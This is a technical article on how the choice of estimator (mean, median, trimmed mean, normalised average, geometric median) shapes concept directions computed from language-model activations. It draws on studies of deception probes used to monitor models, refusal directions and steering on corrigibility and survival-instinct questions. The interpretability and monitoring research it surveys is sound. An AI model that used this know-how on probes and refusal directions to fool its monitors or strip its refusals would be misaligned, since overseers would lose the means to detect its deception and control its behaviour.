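# How the choice of mean, median, trimmed mean or contrastive PCA changes the concept directions found in language models

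## How a concept direction is computed from a model's activations

A concept direction is a vector that tracks one behaviour or idea, such as refusal or deception, inside a language model. To compute one, researchers run the model on prompts that show the behaviour and on prompts that lack it, record the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), and reduce the two sets of activations to a single vector. They can use the vector as a probe, which detects the behaviour, or for steering, which means adding it to the model's activations to change what the model does.

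An estimator is the rule that turns the recorded activations into one vector. The usual estimator is the difference of means, which is the average over prompts with the behaviour minus the average over prompts without it. Using a median or a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme values) instead limits the influence of unusual prompts. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most, and contrastive PCA does the same after subtracting a multiple of the covariance of a background dataset. These estimators can return different directions from the same prompts because they give different prompts the most influence.

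### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) write the state after a given layer as a matrix with one row per token. An activation here means one row of such a matrix, which is what the model has computed at a particular layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a study of lie detection, each activation holds 8,192 numbers.

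A researcher has to pick a layer and a token before estimating a direction. One way to pick the layer is to steer at every layer and compare the effects. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) did this in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, using 50 held-out questions per behaviour. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. For detection, researchers more often pick the layer by a probe's score. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because probes there had transferred best between domains in an earlier analysis.

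Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a causal test to choose which layer and token to read activations from. They ran a model on a prompt ending in a false statement ("Chicago is in Canada"), replaced a single activation with its counterpart from a matching prompt with a true statement ("Toronto is in Canada"), and measured how much the model's preference between the answers "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. The influential activations were at the city name, the last word of the statement, the full stop after it, and the end of the prompt. They chose the full stop. At the last word, the main axes of variation sometimes reflected which word it was, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether true or false.

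Activations are often taken from the last token of the prompt, because the model has processed the whole prompt by then, but this does not suit every behaviour. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte et al., 2024) uses the first 16 tokens of the reply, on the reasoning that compliance shows most at the start, where a model writes "Sorry, I cannot" or "Sure, here is". *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that a fixed token index often landed on padding or the end-of-sequence token by mistake, so it took activations from the closing parenthesis of each model's multiple-choice answer instead.

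How much the choice of tokens and layer matters seems to depend on the task. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the choice of tokens explained 0.6% of the variance in probe performance and the choice of layer 2.7%. The choice of instruction pair, which told the model to be honest or deceptive, explained 70.6%. By contrast, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that reading activations at the chat-format marker that closes a header, rather than the one that opens it, raised success at steering towards moods from about 73% to 99%.

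### From two sets of prompts to one direction

Many datasets consist of contrast pairs, which are two prompts, or two responses to one prompt, that differ in whether the behaviour is present. Panickssery and colleagues built theirs from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with A for yes and B for no. The two members of the pair are identical except for the letter at the end, where the researchers read the activation. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels whatever the members share. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the members of a deception pair differ only in the persona assigned by the system prompt.

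Write $h_i^+$ for the activation of the $i$-th prompt with the behaviour, $h_i^-$ for its partner without it, and $N$ for the number of pairs. The difference of means is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right) = \bar{h}^+ - \bar{h}^-$$

where the bars denote averages. The two forms are equal, so for this estimator it makes no difference which positive goes with which negative. Pairing still affects what the two classes contain, and it matters for any estimator that looks at the differences one by one.

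A difference of means uses only the two averages, so the prompts don't have to come in pairs. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes its refusal direction by taking the average last-token activation on 450 harmful prompts, subtracting the average on 450 harmless ones, and scaling the result to unit length. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so the direction reflects any consistent difference in topic or phrasing between the two collections as well as harmfulness. Anthropic's *assistant axis* is also a difference of means, between a model's activations as the Assistant and its activations in other personas drawn from a set of 275 characters.

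### Origins

Probing is older than steering. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to 2016 work on what information a simple linear classifier could read from a network's layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced steering by subtraction. It used a single pair of prompts, such as one expressing love and one expressing hate, and added the difference between their activations back into the model. That difference also reflects everything else that distinguishes the two prompts. Panickssery and colleagues noted that the technique did not work consistently across behaviours, and averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. They called this contrastive activation addition.

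Two months before them, Marks and Tegmark had applied the same subtraction to true and false statements, calling it mass-mean probing. That same month, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined detection and steering in one research programme in *Representation Engineering*. They listed the difference between class averages as a possible estimator but mostly used the first principal component of the paired differences. The choice of estimator has therefore been unsettled from the start. Im and Li (2025) later proved, in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, that shifting negatives by the average difference minimises the mean squared error between them and their positive partners.

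### Detecting and steering with the direction

To use $v$ as a probe, compute the projection of a new activation $h$ on it and compare the result with a threshold $\tau$:

$$s(h) = v^\top h, \qquad \text{flag the behaviour if } s(h) > \tau$$

The direction and the threshold are separate estimates. Von Rütte and colleagues, for example, use the difference of means as the direction and fit only the threshold, by logistic regression. A probe of this kind takes almost no compute to run and needs only tens to hundreds of labelled examples. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes growing use of such probes to monitor deployed models.

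Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt. Beaglehole and colleagues add a separate vector at every layer and every token. The usable range of $\alpha$ depends heavily on where the vector is added. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used factors of up to 50 on a Gemma model when adding the vector only to the last prompt token, up to 5 when adding it to all prompt tokens, and up to 3 when adding it to every prompt and output token.

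The size of the push is $\alpha$ times the length of $v$, so an estimator that returns a longer vector steers more strongly at the same $\alpha$, even if the vector points the same way. A fair comparison has to match the lengths or tune $\alpha$ separately for each estimator. Im and Li tune $\alpha$ for each estimator, choosing from six multipliers between 0.5 and 3 on validation data.

### Measuring the result

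Accuracy is the share of prompts that a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold, unlike AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt without it, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. AUROC can improve while results at a particular threshold get much worse. For one deception probe in *The Geometry of Lies*, read at the first token of the response, AUROC rose from 0.753 at layer 20 to 0.876 at layer 44, while the share of lies it flagged at the benchmark's threshold fell from 33% to 14%.

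To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0 means they are perpendicular. Random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.7 between two concept directions indicates a good deal of shared content, even though the angle between them is about 45 degrees.

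Zou and colleagues note that a probe's success shows only a correlation between activations and a concept, and that causal claims need an intervention. Steering is one such intervention, and its simplest test is the probability a model gives to the answer that matches the behaviour. On corrigibility questions (whether the model accepts correction and modification), Panickssery and colleagues raised that probability in Llama 2 13B Chat from 0.57 to 0.83 with a coefficient of 1, and lowered it to 0.45 with a coefficient of −1. On sycophancy questions, both coefficients lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56. For free text, they had GPT-4 rate each answer for the behaviour. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) measures conduct more directly, by how many dollars the steered model shares in a bargaining game or whether it cooperates.

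Gains on multiple-choice questions should be treated with some suspicion, because steering may favour an answer's letter rather than its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built directions from questions about social norms in which A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters at test time without changing the directions. Under one reassignment, steering moved the models' scores by 3.07 units towards the target answer's old letter and by 0.97 units away from the target answer itself. On a dataset of moral judgements about actions, the effect mostly followed the meaning.

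A direction can also produce the intended behaviour but harm the model in other ways. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how strongly the target concept appeared and how much fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety declined. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, and no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a generated prompt without causing more side effects. Their evaluation also measures how much the steering effect varies between training sets of the same size, which is directly relevant to the choice of estimator.

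### A five-pair example

Real activations have too many dimensions to check by hand, so we can compare the estimators on a made-up two-dimensional dataset. Axis 1 is the concept, and axis 2 is an unrelated feature, such as prompt format.

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (2, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) |
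| 4 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 5 | (2, 10) | (0, 0) | (2, 10) |

The intended direction is axis 1, which separates the classes perfectly because every positive scores 2 on it and every negative scores 0. The members of each of the first four pairs match on axis 2, so subtracting one from the other cancels the format and leaves a difference exactly along axis 1. The fifth positive is an outlier prompt with a value of 10 on axis 2, and its partner doesn't cancel any of that value, so the full 10 remains in their difference.

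Suppose an estimator returned the diagonal (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off. The positives would score 2, 3, 1, 2 and 12, and the negatives 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0. Of the 25 comparisons between a positive and a negative, the positive wins 24 and ties one, for an AUROC of 0.98. It is hard to tell from this AUROC that half of the direction's squared length is format. The problem is easier to see with a threshold halfway between the two class averages, at 2, because only two of the five positives score above it.

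We want to know how far each estimator turns away from axis 1 on these ten points, and which prompt is responsible. A prompt's influence is how far the estimated direction moves when that prompt is added or removed. Here axis 2 is labelled as format, so an estimator should ignore the fifth prompt's value of 10. Axes in real activations have no labels, so the same coordinates could belong to a badly formatted prompt or to a rare form of deception that the other four prompts never show. In the second case, an estimator that ignored the 10 would discard part of the behaviour it was meant to find.

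## The mean: what it optimises and which prompts dominate it

In the five-pair example, the differences average to (2, 2), so the difference of means points 45 degrees away from the concept axis, even though four of the five pairs agree exactly on the right direction. Two arguments still support the mean, the field's default estimator. One is that no other vector has a lower squared error on these pairs, and the other doesn't depend on squared error. Both arguments have conditions, and one extreme prompt can greatly affect each.

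### Why the mean minimises squared error

Write $d_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$ for the difference within pair $i$. If we shift every negative activation by the same vector $v$, the error left over on pair $i$ is $d_i - v$. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert d_i - v\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert d_i - \bar d\,\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2$$

Writing $d_i - v$ as $(d_i - \bar d) + (\bar d - v)$ and expanding the square gives this equation. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $v$, and the second is zero only when $v = \bar d$, so the mean of the paired differences is the unique minimiser.

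Im and Li state the theorem for any joint distribution of positive and negative activations with finite means. They don't assume that the activations are Gaussian or that all pairs share the same shift. If the pairs do share a shift $v^*$, meaning each positive activation equals its negative partner plus $v^*$, the mean recovers $v^*$ exactly.

On the toy data, shifting by (2, 2) leaves a squared error of 4 on each of the first four pairs and 64 on the fifth, for an average of 16. Shifting by (2, 0) leaves no error on the first four pairs and 100 on the fifth, for an average of 20. By this measure (2, 2) is better, even though it fits none of the pairs exactly. Squaring makes one error of 10 count as much as a hundred errors of 1, so minimising the average squared error can introduce small errors on many pairs to reduce a large error on one.

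The objective also weights every coordinate equally, so an error of 2 on the format axis adds as much to the total as an error of 2 on the concept axis, regardless of how each affects the model's output.

### What a low squared error does not guarantee

The average error can be low even when the errors on particular prompts are large, and Im and Li point out that outliers can cause this. A more systematic problem is that the objective only concerns moving negatives to positives, whereas people usually steer every prompt at test time, including those where the model would have behaved as intended anyway. Im and Li found that on multiple-choice questions where the unsteered Llama model already favoured the intended answer, adding the mean difference lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours tested. The drop ranged from 6.6 percentage points for one-boxing (a choice in a decision-theory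 puzzle) to 53.3 for survival instinct. The method still had the best overall scores in their comparison because it raised the probability so much on the other questions.

A single shift fits all the prompts better when their differences are similar. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the cosine between each training difference and the mean for 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher cosines. When the differences vary widely, the mean still minimises the total squared error, but it may describe any one of them poorly.

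The theorem doesn't guarantee a good probe either. *Selective Steering* (2026) describes the mean difference as the direction that "maximally separates the two classes". This is true of the class averages, because of all unit-length directions, it gives the largest gap between the projected averages. But a probe has to separate individual prompts, which also depends on how widely each class spreads around its average.

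In the toy data, the gap between the class averages is 2.83 along the unit-length diagonal and only 2 along axis 1, so the diagonal is better by that criterion. However, the positives' scores on the diagonal have a standard deviation of 2.86, which is larger than the gap, while their scores on axis 1 have no spread. This is why the halfway threshold did so badly on the diagonal. Accounting for spread requires the covariance of the activations, which the mean does not use.

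### The worst-case argument for steering

Nora Belrose gave a different justification in a 2023 blog post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. She worried that the researcher's labels might not match the concept the model uses. For example, labels for truth might reflect common human misconceptions, or the model might rely on something correlated with truth but distinct from it. She asked whether any direction is safe to steer along despite such a mismatch.

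Suppose the model computes its own version of the concept as a linear score, $\eta(h) = \beta^\top h + a$, where the researcher doesn't know $\beta$. The argument assumes that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than any constant guess, as measured by a loss that is convex in the score and never rises when the score moves towards the correct label. The usual classification losses, such as cross-entropy, meet both conditions.

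Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means. We first show that $\beta^\top\delta > 0$, so the model's direction is less than 90 degrees from the difference of means. If it weren't, the average score on positives would be no higher than the average score on negatives. Replacing each score by its class average can't raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages by the overall average then can't lower the positives' score or raise the negatives' score, so again the loss can't rise. This leaves a constant guess that does at least as well as $\eta$, which contradicts the assumption.

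Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top\delta > 0$ beats a constant guess after suitable rescaling and a change of offset. So the assumption rules out half of the possible directions but doesn't narrow down which of the rest the model uses.

Steering by adding a unit vector $u$ to the activation changes the model's score by $\beta^\top u$. If $u$ has any component perpendicular to $\delta$, some permitted $\beta$ has a huge component in the opposite direction, and steering along $u$ would then lower the score by an arbitrarily large amount. Only $u = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ has no such component, so it is the best choice in the worst case.

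This result guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. The model's $\beta$ may be almost perpendicular to $\delta$, in which case steering moves the score only slightly in the right direction. The argument also assumes that the model's readout is linear at the layer where we intervene. It covers only editing. EleutherAI notes that difference-of-means probes have also held up well when the test data differ from the training data, but leaves the explanation to future work. A follow-up EleutherAI post extends a similar result to concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from the activations.

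The most important condition for choosing an estimator is that $\delta$ is the difference between the *true* class means, because a researcher has only an estimate. Suppose the fifth toy prompt is a formatting accident, so that the true difference is (2, 0), and the model reads the concept with $\beta = (1, -2)$. This $\beta$ satisfies the condition, since $\beta^\top(2, 0) = 2$. But steering with the estimated vector (2, 2) changes the model's score by $2 - 4 = -2$, so one bad prompt reverses the effect that the argument was supposed to guarantee.

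### How far one prompt can move the mean

If we remove prompt $x_i$ from a class of $n$ prompts with average $\bar x$, the average moves by

$$\bar x_{-i} - \bar x = \frac{\bar x - x_i}{n-1}$$

The shift is proportional to the prompt's distance from the mean, with no upper limit. Adding a new prompt $x$ similarly shifts the mean by $(x - \bar x)/(n+1)$. The table shows the effect of removing the positive prompts from the toy data one at a time, while keeping all five negatives.

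| Positive removed | New difference of means | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 4 | (2, 2.5) | 6° |
| 2 | (2, 2.25) | 3° |
| 3 | (2, 2.75) | 9° |
| 5 | (2, 0) | 45° |

If the fifth prompt's format value were 100 instead of 10, the estimate would be (2, 20), which is 84 degrees off. Increasing this one value further could bring the estimate as close as we like to the format axis. A median avoids this problem because it limits how far one prompt can move the estimate.

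The direction turns only when the mean moves perpendicular to it. Suppose the fifth positive were (12, 0), an extreme case of the concept. The difference of means would be (4, 0), which points in exactly the right direction but is twice as long as it would be without that prompt. The ranking of prompts in detection would stay the same, but steering with the same coefficient would be twice as strong.

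Five pairs is an unrealistically small dataset. With 450 prompts in each class, as in the refusal direction described earlier, removing one prompt moves the class average by only 1/449 of the prompt's distance from it. For the removal to turn the direction by 10 degrees, the prompt would have to be about 79 times as far from its class average as the two class averages are from each other, which seems unlikely for an ordinary prompt.

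Groups of unusual prompts are a more realistic concern. Suppose that 9 of the 450 positives, or 2%, share an offset perpendicular to the concept and ten times as long as the distance between the class averages. They shift the positive average by 2% of that offset, which turns the direction by about 11 degrees. If the nine offsets were equally long but perpendicular to one another, they would partly average out and turn the direction by less than 4 degrees. So the mean is fairly robust to scattered oddities in a large dataset, but much less so to a small set of prompts that are odd in the same way.

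We should expect a shared offset from both a systematic error and a minority behaviour. Nine prompts with the same broken template would have one, and nine examples of a rare kind of deception might too. The formula for influence does not distinguish between these cases.

### Each pair's share of the direction

Removing prompts one at a time shows how the estimate would change. We can also ask how much of the current estimate each pair supplies. Since $v$ is the average of the differences, its squared length is the average of their projections on it. This gives each pair a share:

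$$s_i = \frac{d_i^\top v}{\sum_j d_j^\top v} = \frac{d_i^\top v}{N\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

The shares sum to 1. In the toy data, with $v = (2, 2)$, each of the first four pairs has a projection of 4 and the fifth has 24. The total is 40, so the extreme pair supplies 60% of the direction and each other pair 10%.

A pair's share can be negative if its difference points against the mean, in which case it cancels part of what the other pairs contribute. *GrAInS* (2025), a steering method for language and vision-language models, uses PCA instead of averaging on the grounds that differences vary in magnitude and so "naive averaging can cancel out signals". But unequal lengths alone don't cause cancellation. The differences must have opposing components, and unequal lengths then determine which side prevails.

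A large share doesn't show that a pair is harmful. If we replace the fifth difference with (12, 0), the mean becomes (4, 0), and the fifth pair's projection is 48 out of a total of 80, again exactly 60%. But removing the pair doesn't turn the direction. We should therefore compute the share and the leave-one-out turn together. If the share is large and the turn is small, the pair's difference is larger than the others but points in roughly the same direction as their mean. If both are large, someone should read the prompt.

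### Scaling every difference to length one

A simple way to handle long differences is to divide each by its own length before averaging, so that every pair contributes only its direction. In the toy data, the first four differences become (1, 0) and the fifth becomes about (0.20, 0.98). Their average is (0.84, 0.20), which is 13 degrees from axis 1 instead of 45. Even if the fifth prompt's format value were infinite, the error would be only 14 degrees, because its difference would still be just one of five unit vectors in the average.

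The two averages are closely related. Let $r_i$ be the length of difference $i$ and $u_i$ its direction, so that $d_i = r_i u_i$. Then

$$\bar d = \bar r\,\bar u + \operatorname{Cov}(r, u)$$

where the last term is the average of $(r_i - \bar r)(u_i - \bar u)$. If a difference's length has nothing to do with where it points, this term is near zero and both methods give nearly the same direction. They disagree when the long differences point somewhere unusual, as the fifth one does here.

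Normalising gives every pair equal weight, even one whose members barely differ and whose difference may be mostly noise. Adding a sixth pair to the toy data, with a difference of (0, 0.1), turns the ordinary mean by 0.3 degrees but the normalised average by 12 degrees, leaving it 25 degrees off. Normalising also makes the result depend on how the examples are paired, and it shortens the averaged vector from 2.83 to 0.86.

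*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested normalised averaging on 20 concepts, including sycophancy, hedging and a fixation on cooking. For each concept, a language model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. The researchers applied each pair to 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. They then searched for the best layer and coefficient for each vector, so vector length shouldn't decide the comparison.

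On Gemma 3 27B, normalising improved steering for 12 of the 20 concepts and never lowered the score by more than one point on a 100-point scale. The largest gain was 6.54 points, for a concept about the Golden Gate Bridge, where a small set of differences was roughly ten times as long as the rest. Concepts whose differences varied more in length also tended to gain more from normalising (r = 0.65). We would expect this from the covariance argument if the unusually long differences pointed in unhelpful directions.

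This pattern did not hold for Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.3 70B, where the lengths varied less. On Llama, the ordinary mean gave the best result for 14 of the 20 concepts, compared with 5 of 20 on Gemma 3 27B. (The search also included a third method, which averages only the instruction pairs that agree with each other.) Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend normalising by default on Gemma 3 27B and using the ordinary mean on the other two models. I would not read much into the 6.54, since it is the largest of 20 differences, but the absence of any sizeable loss on Gemma 3 27B is encouraging.

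They also tried to improve the mean by reweighting the instruction pairs. Giving less weight to inconsistent pairs left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine above 0.99, and raised the score by 0.1 points on average over eight concepts. Dropping the most inconsistent pair lowered the score by 0.7 points, because that pair contributed useful signal more often than noise. Reweighting instruction pairs cannot fix a concept whose direction changes from question to question, and most of the variation in direction depended on the question. Averaged over the three models, the question accounted for 42% of the variation, the instruction pair for 16%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 42%.

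### A case where normalising hardly mattered

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) builds a direction that makes Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model, spend less time checking its own work. A trained pair of models translates activations into text and back, using activations from points where the reasoning model is about to express doubt. Vitenko edited each text so that it predicted a continuation of the solution instead of a check, then took the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and original texts. The final direction is the mean of 35 such differences, all from one reasoning trace.

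Normalising the 35 differences first, or averaging them raw, gave directions with a cosine of 0.99914. That is an angle of about 2.4 degrees. A larger set of 465 differences from 30 traces allowed a comparison of behaviour on 120 mathematics questions:

| Direction | Mean tokens generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2,158 | 92.5% |
| Normalised average | 1,344 | 92.5% |
| Raw average | 1,290 | 92.5% |
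| Random direction of equal length | 2,151 | 89.2% |

Both averages shortened the answers by about 40%, and the test is too small to tell whether one works better. They probably gave similar results because these differences were unusually uniform. Every edit replaced the last paragraph of a description with the same fixed template, so it was unlikely that a few differences would be both much longer than the others and different in direction.

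The wording of that template affected the direction far more than the averaging rule did. Five paraphrases of it produced directions with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.754, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees.

### When a few coordinates are very large

The mean is sensitive to unusual coordinates as well as unusual prompts. In some language models, a few entries in the activation vectors take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were only 30 to 40.

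*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the largest coordinate holds 59% of the total variance in Qwen2.5-7B, 32% in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.4% in OLMo-3-7B. The Llama figure is perhaps surprising given the modest maximum for Llama-3-8B, but the studies used different releases, and these measurements depend heavily on which tokens one includes.

The difference of means is noisier in coordinates with high variance, whether or not the classes differ there. If prompts are independent, the variance of a class average in one coordinate is that coordinate's variance divided by the number of prompts. So if the classes also have similar spread, a coordinate with 59% of the variance accounts for 59% of the expected squared sampling error in the difference of means.

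Large coordinates can also make different concepts look alike. Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports a cosine of 0.90 between two mean-difference directions in Qwen built from different collections of moral text. A comparable pair in OLMo, which has no such dominant coordinate, has a cosine of 0.36. The Qwen vectors may mostly share one very large entry, so their cosine alone doesn't show that the model has a single moral direction.

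However, at least some large entries seem to matter for steering and are not just artefacts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) found that a few coordinates hold a disproportionate share of the squared length of a refusal direction. Steering with a similar number of the smallest entries failed. The researchers interpret a large entry as a sign that the coordinate discriminates well between harmful and harmless prompts. This goes a little too far, because a difference of 5 between the averages means much less in a coordinate that usually varies by 50 than in one that varies by 1.

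The standard remedy is to divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. If $\delta_j$ is the difference of means in coordinate $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation, the standardised direction has entries $\delta_j/\sigma_j$. To steer the model, we have to convert this direction back to the original units by multiplying by $\sigma_j$, which returns $\delta_j$. Standardising therefore changes the steering vector only if the researcher skips this conversion. It does change the cosines between directions, and it changes a probe, whose weights on the original activations become $\delta_j/\sigma_j^2$.

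In the toy data, the standard deviation over all ten activations is 1 on the concept axis and about 3.1 on the format axis. Standardising changes the probe's weights to (2, 0.21), which is 6 degrees from the concept axis, and a halfway threshold now classifies all ten prompts correctly. But most of the spread on the format axis comes from the fifth prompt. If its value of 10 represented a rare form of deception, standardising would have made the probe less sensitive to that form.

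Reblitz-Richardson summarised the effect on real models with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. It is $(\sum_k \lambda_k)^2 / \sum_k \lambda_k^2$, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th principal component. Standardising raised the ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen, from 1.5 to 89 in Llama, and from 43 to 94 in OLMo. Before standardising, almost all the variance in Qwen's activations lay along a single dimension.

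Standardising also made a comparison on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, clearer. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the model's refusal direction overlapped with a direction for harmfulness and with moral content unrelated to harm. The raw overlaps were 0.57 and 0.22, and after standardising they were 0.49 and 0.13. The overlap with harmfulness therefore went from 2.6 to 3.8 times the overlap with the other moral content.

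How much this matters depends on the token. In Llama, the dominant coordinate appeared at tokens inside the request. Reblitz-Richardson found no comparable outlier at the control token just before the model's reply, where researchers usually read refusal, and standardising made little difference to the random baseline there. A refusal direction read at that token is therefore less vulnerable to such outliers than a direction averaged over the text of the prompt.

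Standardising is not always enough. Reblitz-Richardson also tried deleting every coordinate that held more than 5% of the variance, and the two repairs gave opposite answers on whether refusal overlaps with moral concepts more than control directions do. After standardising, the overlap was 0.20 for refusal and 0.10 for the controls. After deletion, it was 0.21 for refusal and between 0.45 and 0.55 for the controls. Neither repair can be trusted in such cases, so Reblitz-Richardson advises reading the activations at another token or in another prompt format.

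## Medians and trimmed means: how they limit unusual prompts

Whether to limit an outlier prompt's influence depends on why it is an outlier. Its activation may be extreme for a reason unrelated to the concept, for example because the researcher read it at a token where a few coordinates take enormous values. The prompt may not belong in the dataset, such as a harmless request that someone labelled harmful. Or it may belong there but show a behaviour that is rare in the dataset, and it could be the example a safety researcher most wants to keep.

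*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) further divides contamination into random corruption, mislabelling and coordinated corruption. Random corruption has no pattern, as when a faulty script fills some prompts with gibberish. Mislabelling swaps the labels on genuine examples. In coordinated corruption, the bad examples all represent one other behaviour. This kind is especially hard to tell from a minority behaviour, because both give their prompts a shared offset.

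Some bad prompts are barely outliers. Suppose a typical prompt is five times as far from its class average as the two class averages are from each other, and the prompts are spread over many dimensions. A negative prompt mislabelled as positive is then only about 2% farther from the positive average than a typical positive prompt is, so its distance is little help in identifying it.

The usual measure of an estimator's resistance to outliers is its breakdown point. This is the smallest share of prompts that can push the estimate arbitrarily far when replaced with arbitrary values. For the mean that share is effectively zero, since one prompt is enough. In *ROPOLL*, a study of how to combine scores from panels of language-model judges, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) note that the highest possible breakdown point is one half for any estimator that shifts along with the data.

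### Working one coordinate at a time

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value in each coordinate separately. In the five-pair example, the positives' values on the format axis are −1, 0, 0, 1 and 10, so their median is 0. Every positive has the value 2 on the concept axis, so the positive centre is (2, 0). The negative centre is (0, 0), and the difference is (2, 0), with no error. Raising the 10 to a million would not change the median, because it would still be the largest value.

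The coordinate-wise trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It sorts the values in each coordinate, discards a share $\tau$ from each end, and averages the rest. Discarding one format value from each end of the positives leaves 0, 0 and 1, which average 1/3. The negatives still average 0, so the direction is (2, 1/3), about 9 degrees off. Trimming removed the outlier but also the −1 that had balanced the 1, which caused the remaining error.

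If five paired differences have format values of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, trimming one value from each end removes the 10 and leaves a mean of zero. With ordinary means, averaging the paired differences gives the same result as subtracting one class average from the other, but with trimmed means or medians the two methods can give different results. Anyone who reports a trimmed-mean direction should therefore state whether they trimmed the paired differences or each class separately.

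Both coordinate-wise estimators also depend on the choice of axes. If three positives lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and all negatives lie at the origin, the mean of the positives is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values in every coordinate are zero, so the median gives no direction. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along (1, 1, 1), all three positives have the same value on that axis, and the median keeps it. If the original axes stood for three equally common forms of deception, the median would remove all three, even though together they make up the whole class.

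Treating coordinates separately can also miss a prompt that has an ordinary value in each coordinate but an unusual combination of values. Acharya and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer the geometric median when a judge's scores look plausible one attribute at a time but make no sense together.

### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the prompts:

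$$m = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - z\rVert$$

The geometric median is the point $m$ that minimises the total distance to the prompts, whereas the mean minimises the total squared distance. Without the square, a prompt's influence on the estimate doesn't grow with its distance. At the minimum, the unit vectors from $m$ towards the prompts sum to zero, unless $m$ coincides with a prompt. Minsker and Strawn (2023) note in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* that the geometric median is unique unless the data all lie on a line. The positives in the toy data do lie on a line, so their geometric median is the ordinary median. There are five of them, so the median is the middle one, and the estimate is again (2, 0).

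Researchers usually compute the geometric median by Weiszfeld's algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average with weights equal to one over each prompt's distance from the current estimate:

$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i h_i/\lVert h_i - m\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert h_i - m\rVert}$$

The normalised average scales every paired difference to length one before averaging. It has the same direction as the first estimate from the geometric median algorithm, if the algorithm runs on the paired differences and starts from zero. Later steps measure distances from the current estimate instead of from zero. On the toy data, the error falls from 13 degrees after one step to 3.5 after two and 0.9 after three.

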